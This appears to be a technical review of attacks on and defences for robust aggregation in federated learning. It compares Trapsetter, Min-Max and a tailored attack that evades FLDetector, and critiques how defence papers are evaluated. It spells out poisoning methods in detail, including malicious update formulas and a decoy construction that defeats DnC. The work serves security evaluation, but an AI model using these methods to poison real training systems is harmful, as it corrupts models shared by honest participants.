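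The tests of the hybrid defence used 30 clients, all of whom took part in every round and up to 40% of whom were malicious. The server chose among six defences, including DnC, Krum, the median, trimmed mean and Centered Clipping. The tasks were to classify clothing images, CIFAR-10 images and people's activities from smartphone motion sensors. Averaged over the attacks, the hybrid defence did better than any single rule, but Krum did better on the clothing images when 40% of clients ran the attack from *Fall of Empires* that reverses the direction of the honest updates.

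Accuracy depended on the server using validation data to choose a rule. When Yue and colleagues had it choose at random instead, accuracy sometimes fell sharply, for example under the attack from *Fall of Empires* and under relocated orthogonal perturbation. A validation set of only ten examples was occasionally worse than choosing at random, because the server picked whichever rule happened to suit those ten. A set of 100 worked well, and increasing it to 1,000 added little. Testing every rule also took longer, at 1.2 seconds per aggregation on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.3 for Krum alone, although a server could run the rules in parallel.

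The 100 examples resemble a secret key in that the server never has to share them and can replace them if they leak, but an attacker with similar data can often predict the server's choice without them. For a model that is right half the time, accuracy measured on 100 random examples has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The attacker will therefore have trouble predicting the choice when two candidates are about equally accurate, which is when the choice matters least. If one candidate is much worse than the others, the attacker's own examples will probably reveal it too. The validation set protects the server mainly by exposing bad results, and it would still expose most of them if the attacker had a copy. It would fail against an attacker who used the copy to build a model that did well on those 100 examples and badly elsewhere.

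Yue and colleagues also designed an attack, Trapsetter, to show that the hybrid defence is not secure. The attacker first estimates the global model that the server would get by averaging the honest updates. It then searches nearby for a "trap", a set of parameters with especially low accuracy. To keep the search manageable, it looks in only two directions, one opposite to the honest average and one random, and uses its own data to measure the accuracy at each point on a grid. The malicious clients then send updates meant to pull the model towards the trap.

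Under the hybrid defence with 30% of clients malicious, Trapsetter lowered accuracy by about 8% to 10% more than most other attacks did. A version that could not see the honest updates also beat the other attacks in most cases. Neither version needs to know which rule the server selects in any round, so hiding the selection would not stop either. Plain averaging serves as the attack's surrogate rule.

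How much the trap itself contributes is less clear. If *M* clients take part and *A* of them are malicious, each malicious client sends

(ζ*M*/*A*)(*w* − *w*ₜ) − (1/*A*) × the sum of the honest updates

where *w* is the current global model, *w*ₜ is the trap and ζ sets the strength of the pull. (Updates here are old parameters minus new ones.) Under plain averaging, the second term cancels the honest updates exactly, and the first moves the model a fraction ζ of the way to the trap. Yue and colleagues set ζ to 0.001 by default, so the model would cover only a thousandth of the distance in a round. Nearly all of the malicious update is then a reversed and enlarged copy of the honest average, which is also what the attack from *Fall of Empires* sends. Some of Trapsetter's advantage may therefore come from the size of that reversed copy and not from the search for a trap.

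### Secrecy as protection and as an assumption

An operator can follow Kerckhoffs's principle by designing and testing a server as if attackers knew its aggregation rule, and still keep the rule private. Attackers would have to spend time discovering the rule, and some would give up. If the rule leaked, the server would be only as vulnerable as the operator's tests had already shown.

A claim of robustness means something different if it depends on the aggregation rule being secret. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, where the attacker sees all the honest updates, show how much assuming secrecy can change a comparison. The table gives the accuracy that remains under the strongest AGR-agnostic attack when the rule is secret, and under the tailored attack when it is known.

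| Server's rule | Accuracy if the rule is secret | Accuracy if the attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) | 35.3% | 19.8% |
| Median | 25.9% | 24.6% |

An operator who tested only agnostic attacks would conclude that AFA is almost as good as Multi-Krum and much better than the median. If attackers then learned the rule, AFA would be the worst of the three. On these figures, AFA still does better than the median on average as long as the chance of a leak is below about 66%. But Multi-Krum is better than AFA whether or not the rule leaks, so an operator who also tested tailored attacks would have no reason to rely on secrecy by choosing AFA.

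The operator knows its own aggregation rule, so it can test the system against both attackers who know the rule and attackers who don't. The difference between the two results shows how much of the system's protection depends on secrecy. Outsiders cannot measure that difference if the operator hides the rule from them, so clients have to rely on the operator's claims about how well the system would resist attacks if the rule leaked.

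## How to judge attacks and defences under each assumption

Attack papers and defence papers need opposite assumptions about what the attacker knows. An attack paper shows that at least one attack works, so its claim is stronger if its attacker knows less. A defence paper claims that every attack of some kind fails, so its claim is weaker if it tests the defence only against attackers who don't know the aggregation rule.

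### What success and failure prove

Attackers can ignore what they know, so knowing more never reduces the most damage they can do. A successful attack therefore shows that any attacker with the same knowledge or more can do at least that much damage. A failed attack does not establish a maximum, because a better attack may exist.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar convention in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Researchers proposing attacks usually try to force a particular wrong answer, because an attacker who can do that can also meet the easier goal of causing any error. Researchers proposing defences usually test against attackers who would accept any wrong answer, because a model that resists them also resists attackers who need a particular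 one.

| | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| AGR-agnostic attack | The rule is vulnerable whether or not the attacker knows it | The rule resists this attack; tailored attacks may still work |
| Tailored attack | The rule is vulnerable to attackers who know it or guess it | Some evidence that the rule is robust at both levels of knowledge, if the attack was a good one |

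A defence paper needs to test both AGR-agnostic and aggregation-aware attacks, because published aggregation-aware attacks sometimes do less damage than agnostic ones. The defence should be judged by its worst result, since a real attacker would choose the most harmful attack available.

An agnostic attack also needs tests on many aggregation rules, including some that played no part in its design. The claim that it works without knowledge of the server's rule covers every rule the server might run, and success against one shows only that this rule is vulnerable.

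An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the aggregation rule. Khan and colleagues ran Fang and colleagues' attack against trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. With federated averaging, accuracy hardly changed on MNIST but fell by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. If they had tested only on MNIST, trimmed mean would have seemed robust because the task was easy.

### Simple attacks in defence papers

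Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers from leading venues and found that about 40% used simple attacks, such as sending random noise, reversing the signs of an honest update or training on wrong labels. None of these uses the server's aggregation rule. Earlier studies had found such attacks weak, so surviving them is little evidence that a defence works. The survey does not show how many of these papers also used a stronger attack, so the 40% can't be read as the share of defences that lack a serious test.

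Other common choices also make defences look better. About half of the papers gave each client data that resembles the whole dataset, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. MNIST was the most common dataset. Khan and colleagues recommend testing each defence against the strongest existing attacks and against one designed for that defence. They did this for FLDetector, which had performed well against existing attacks.

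### An attack designed against FLDetector

FLDetector predicts each client's update by taking the client's last update and correcting for how the global model has changed since. The further the actual update is from the prediction, the higher the client's suspicion score. The server averages each client's scores over recent rounds, groups the clients by their averages and removes the group with the higher scores.

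In Khan and colleagues' attack, each malicious client calculates the update the server will predict for it and sends that prediction plus a perturbation. The perturbation points in one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's three directions. Its length is the average distance between predicted and actual updates across all clients, so a malicious client looks about as predictable as an ordinary one. The attacker needs to know how FLDetector works. It also needs to see the honest updates to calculate that average.

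The attack works because FLDetector compares each client's update with a prediction based on that client's past updates. Once the server accepts a perturbed update, the next prediction starts from it. If a client adds a perturbation of length 1 in the same direction for ten rounds, its update can end up about 10 away from an honest one, although it was never more than 1 away from the prediction.

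The table shows the results when 20% of clients are malicious. "Missed" is the share of malicious clients that FLDetector failed to remove, and "wrongly removed" is the share of honest clients that it removed.

| Dataset | FedSGD: missed | FedSGD: wrongly removed | FedAvg: missed | FedAvg: wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
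| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Khan and colleagues also tested smaller shares of malicious clients. FLDetector caught every malicious client in only two of the 32 combinations of share, dataset and training scheme, both of them on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD.

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results are the most informative because, before the tailored attack, FLDetector had classified every client correctly on both datasets, even when Khan and colleagues slightly altered the images or labels. On FEMNIST, it had already missed every malicious client, so that row can't be used to judge the value of tailoring.

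Removing honest clients can be as harmful as missing malicious ones. With FedSGD on MNIST, FLDetector removed about 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from 20% to about 31%. On Fashion-MNIST, it removed 14 of the 20 malicious clients but also about 50 honest ones, so the malicious share fell only to about 16%.

These figures measure evasion, not damage. A malicious client that sends exactly the update FLDetector predicts will never be caught, but it may do no harm. Khan and colleagues do not report how much this attack lowered the global model's accuracy, so their experiment refutes FLDetector's claim to detect attackers but does not establish how dangerous the undetected attackers are.

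### What counts as an adaptive attack

A paper's use of an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence being tested, is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences against adversarial examples and got past all of them, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general.

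One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to optimise a quantity that does not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search would fail. This second mistake can also occur in attacks on aggregation rules, because moving the server's output a long way does not always damage the model. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Several targeted only the one or two parts that mattered in a complicated defence.

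The defences in that study protect finished models, whereas an aggregation rule acts during training, so the failure rate does not apply to aggregation rules. Someone testing an aggregation rule should still use the study's method, which is to work out what the rule relies on, build an attack against that, and revise the attack when it fails.

In federated learning, researchers do not even agree on what "adaptive" means. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that the lack of a common definition makes defences hard to compare. It criticises the usual definition, which comes from a backdoor attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. In that attack, the malicious client trains its model to minimise

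α × classification loss + (1 − α) × anomaly penalty

The classification loss covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and the penalty measures how unusual the update looks. The attacker has to find a good value of α by trial and error, so a defence may withstand the attack only because the tester chose a poor value.

The alternative, AutoAdapt, replaces the weighted penalty with limits. The attacker specifies an acceptable range for each quantity the defence measures, and the method searches for a harmful update that stays within all the ranges. Removing the manual search made tests 15 times faster.

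Tramèr and colleagues maintain that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAdapt is consistent with this view because it automates the search only after someone has identified the quantities and their ranges, which requires understanding the defence.

A claim to have tested an aggregation rule against an "adaptive attack" is useful only if readers can tell from the paper whether the attacker ran the server's actual rule or a stand-in, which parameters and private data it had, and whether it could adjust its method between rounds.

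### The test of DnC

DnC is a good test case because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed it in the same paper as their attacks and then designed another attack against it. DnC takes a random subset of the parameters and finds the direction along which the updates vary most. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction. It then discards the updates with the highest scores, usually as many as the assumed number of attackers, and averages the rest. The server can repeat this with other random subsets and average only the updates that are never discarded, but the experiments used a single pass.

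The attack on DnC looks for the largest scaling factor at which DnC keeps all the malicious updates. The table gives attack impact in percentage points for an attacker who sees every honest update and controls 20% of clients. The last column gives the worst impact on the most robust earlier rule.

| Dataset and model | DnC: best agnostic attack | DnC: best attack built for another rule | DnC: attack built for DnC | Best earlier rule: worst attack |
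|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Purchase | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The attack built for DnC was the strongest in every row. With only agnostic attacks, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr would have reported a worst impact of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet instead of 6.1. DnC would still have been far ahead of the earlier rules on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the improvement is small, with a worst-case accuracy of 94.3% for DnC and 94.0% for adaptive federated averaging. The paper's introduction makes the gains on Purchase and MNIST look larger, because its starting figures of 11.6 and 4.4 points match the median's worst results, and the median was not the best earlier rule on either dataset.

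Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried combining DnC with resampling, which is meant to make the updates more alike before the server filters them. They tested this on FEMNIST, whose uneven data had left DnC open to attackers who could see the honest updates. For attackers who could not see those updates, adding resampling raised the largest impact from 12.7 points to 79.1. A good result for a rule on its own may therefore not hold once an operator adds other components.

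Later work neither confirms nor clearly breaks DnC. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker who knows the few main directions in which honest updates vary can avoid detection by confining a malicious update to them. They tested such an attack on two methods they call versions of DnC, but they describe these methods as catching updates that lie outside the main directions. The original DnC removes updates that lie far out along the direction of greatest variation, so confining an update to the main directions could make it easier to catch.

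The benchmark *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks DnC among the best of 17 defences against model poisoning. None of its 15 attacks was designed for DnC, so the ranking adds little to the original evidence about attackers who know the aggregation rule. The benchmark does support the finding about uneven data, since DnC's average accuracy under attack on MNIST with FedSGD was 95.1% when clients' data was alike and 66.1% when it was not.

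### What proofs and certificates add

Unlike experiments, a proof can put an upper limit on the damage. Most proofs about aggregation rules allow the malicious updates to take any value, so they cover attackers with any level of knowledge. For Krum in the ten-client example, the best attack found moves the output by 0.115 and the proved limit is about 0.34, so the true worst case lies between the two. A better attack or a better proof would narrow this range.

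DnC's proof is more restricted. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume that a fraction ε of the updates is malicious, and that neither the honest nor the malicious updates have a standard deviation above σ in any direction. Let μ_B and μ_M be the averages of the two groups. DnC can separate them if

‖μ_B − μ_M‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

"Separate" here means some threshold puts fewer than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. With ε = 0.2, the averages must be at least 5.5σ apart, and even then the proof allows nearly a fifth of the malicious updates to fall below the threshold.

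A limit of 5.5σ is strict in some settings and loose in others. In the idealised model with 10,000 independent parameters, Min-Max sends updates about 100σ from the honest average, easily far enough for the proof to apply. But if all the malicious updates are just under 5.5σ away, DnC may keep them all. They would then make up a quarter of the updates it averages and could shift the result by about 1.4σ. With 40 honest clients, the random error of their average is only about 0.16σ in any one direction. Uneven data makes the limit looser still, because σ has to cover the direction in which honest clients differ most.

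The limit on the spread of the malicious updates also matters, because real attackers have no reason to obey it. Suppose the model in the ten-client example has a second parameter, and the honest clients send values between −0.2 and 0.2 for it. One malicious client acts as a decoy and sends 1 for the first parameter and 1,000,000 for the second. The other sends −100 for the first and 1 for the second.

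The decoy makes the second parameter vary far more than the first, so DnC scores the updates almost entirely by the second. It removes the decoy and the update next furthest from the average, which belongs to the honest client with the lowest second value. The other malicious client survives, and the first parameter averages about −11.6 instead of 1.0. More extreme values would move it further. Choosing random parameters would not help if the decoy were extreme in all of them. The server could defeat this attack by limiting the length of updates, or by removing one update at a time and recalculating the direction after each removal.

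The published attack on DnC makes all the malicious updates identical, so it could not have exposed this weakness. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr adapted it from their attack on Multi-Krum, where identical updates are an advantage. This resembles the mistake Tramèr and colleagues describe of reusing an attack that suited an earlier defence.

Proofs about other rules also have conditions. The benchmark lists nine of its 17 defences as assuming that clients hold equal amounts of identically distributed data. Other proofs guarantee only that training converges. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr object that this means little for neural networks, which can converge to many solutions, some of them poor. In their successful attacks, the models converged to bad solutions.

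Certified defences guarantee individual predictions. Khan and colleagues describe one, Ensemble FL, that trains a separate model on every possible group of *k* clients and returns the label that most of the models choose. A malicious client can affect only the groups it belongs to. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker controls all of those groups' votes, as long as the winning label has a large enough lead.

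The strength of the guarantee depends on how many groups contain an attacker. With 100 clients in groups of ten, two malicious clients affect about 19% of the groups. Each affected group could have switched its vote from one label to another, so a prediction is safe if its label leads by more than 38 percentage points. With 20 malicious clients, about 90% of the groups contain at least one, and the method cannot guarantee any prediction. Groups of one client would reduce that share to 20%, but each model would then learn from a single client's data.

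A certified defence can also reduce accuracy. CRFL, a certified defence against backdoors, limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds random noise to them. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, average accuracy under model poisoning on CIFAR-10 was 51.4% with CRFL and 57.2% with plain averaging. Data poisoning attacks, which CRFL is meant to stop, also succeeded more often with CRFL, at an average of 63.4% compared with 57.9% with plain averaging. The certificate covers only attacks below a certain strength, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that it may give little assurance about stronger attacks.

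### Comparing attacks and defences fairly

A comparison can show the effect of knowing the rule only if the attackers are alike in other respects. The following rules cover the main ways in which published comparisons go wrong:

- Give all the attackers the same view of the honest updates. If one attacker sees them and another has to estimate them, the difference between their results may have nothing to do with the rule.
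- Give them the same kind of control. An attacker with fake clients and no genuine data is not a fair comparison for one with compromised clients.
- Use the same share of malicious clients, calculated in the same way, and the same number of training rounds.
- Choose an agnostic attack's settings without using the rule on which the attack will be tested.
- Report the result for each rule and each attack as well as any average.

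Zhang and colleagues' benchmark follows only some of these rules. It runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on common datasets and models, which removes many of the differences between separate papers. However, it doesn't give all attackers the same knowledge. Attackers who send random noise or reversed updates need only their own clients. LIE and Min-Max use statistics of the honest updates, while Fang and colleagues' attack uses the malicious clients' own updates and simulates Krum. Because the benchmark compares attacks as their designers specified them, its results cannot show how much any one kind of knowledge helps an attacker.

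Defences also differ in the data available to the server. FLTrust ranked first against model poisoning on both datasets, with average accuracies of 92.0% and 72.0%, but its server has a clean dataset that resembles the clients' data. A fair comparison would give the other defences the same data or rank FLTrust separately.

Researchers can avoid tuning an attack on the rule under test by leaving that rule out when they choose the attack's settings. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not do this when they chose their perturbation direction, but doing so would probably have made little difference. On Purchase, one direction worked best against every rule, and on CIFAR-10 another worked best against every rule except Krum, so leaving out any single rule would have led to the same choice. The earlier objection to their agnostic results is therefore weak for these datasets, although a rule based on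 a different principle could favour a different direction.

Averages over attacks are especially misleading for defences, because an attacker who knows the aggregation rule will choose the most damaging attack. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, five attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.7 points under adaptive federated averaging and 29.8 points under median aggregation. Adaptive federated averaging did better on average, but its worst loss was 47.0 points, compared with 40.9 for the median.

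In a more extreme case from the benchmark, plain averaging had a higher mean accuracy on MNIST under model poisoning (62.4%) than Krum (58.4%), even though a single malicious client can make plain averaging return any result. Averaging scored well because most of the benchmark's attacks limit how far they alter their updates so that they pass for honest ones.

For an agnostic attack, averaging results over aggregation rules is more reasonable, because the attacker does not know which rule it will face. However, the average should weight each rule by how likely the attacker is to face it, and published defences are not a sample of the rules companies use.

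### Three claims

The benchmark's averages do not compare attackers who know the aggregation rule with attackers who don't. Random noise, an agnostic attack, reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.3%, and Fang and colleagues' tailored attack reduced it to 50.5%. The version of the tailored attack that Zhang and colleagues describe is built for Krum, so against most of the other defences it relies on a wrong guess about the rule. Random noise does well against defences that fail to limit extreme updates.

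In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's FEMNIST test, Min-Max beat the attack tailored to Multi-Krum. This comparison is fairer because both attackers controlled the same share of clients and had to estimate the honest updates. The result shows that Multi-Krum is vulnerable to attackers who do not know the aggregation rule, but not that knowing the rule is useless.

A paper that tests a new defence only on LIE and Min-Max can claim little more than that the defence resists those two attacks at the tested share of malicious clients. For DnC on FEMNIST, such a test would have missed a much more damaging attack. When the attacker could see the honest updates, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, while Min-Sum, which does not require knowledge of the aggregation rule, lowered it by 79.3. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left LIE out of this test because it was weaker than all their own attacks on FEMNIST.

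Adding Min-Sum would not be enough either, because all three attacks stay close to the honest updates. The defence's designers should also test it against very large updates, malicious clients that play different roles, and a search that runs the defence's own code. If the defence uses private data or random choices, they should repeat the search with and without access to them. These tests don't require a realistic attacker, because the designers can run them with what they already have.

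Calling a tailored attack impractical can be a reasonable objection to the claim that it threatens real systems, but the critic has to identify which assumption is unrealistic and test what happens without it. For DnC on FEMNIST, the assumption that matters is access to the honest updates. Without that access, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points, whether or not the attacker knew the aggregation rule. Anyone who thinks attackers cannot see other clients' updates therefore has good reason to discount the 79-point result, but the secrecy of the rule is not a reason to discount it.

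The same objection fails for the attack on loss-based rejection. That attack counts as tailored, but it uses very large updates, which an attacker could also try without knowing about the defence.

When an attack is used to test a defence, its impracticality is not a valid objection. If a paper claims robustness against attackers who know the aggregation rule, it already assumes that knowledge, so one successful attack tailored to the rule refutes the claim, provided the attack stays within the paper's other assumptions.
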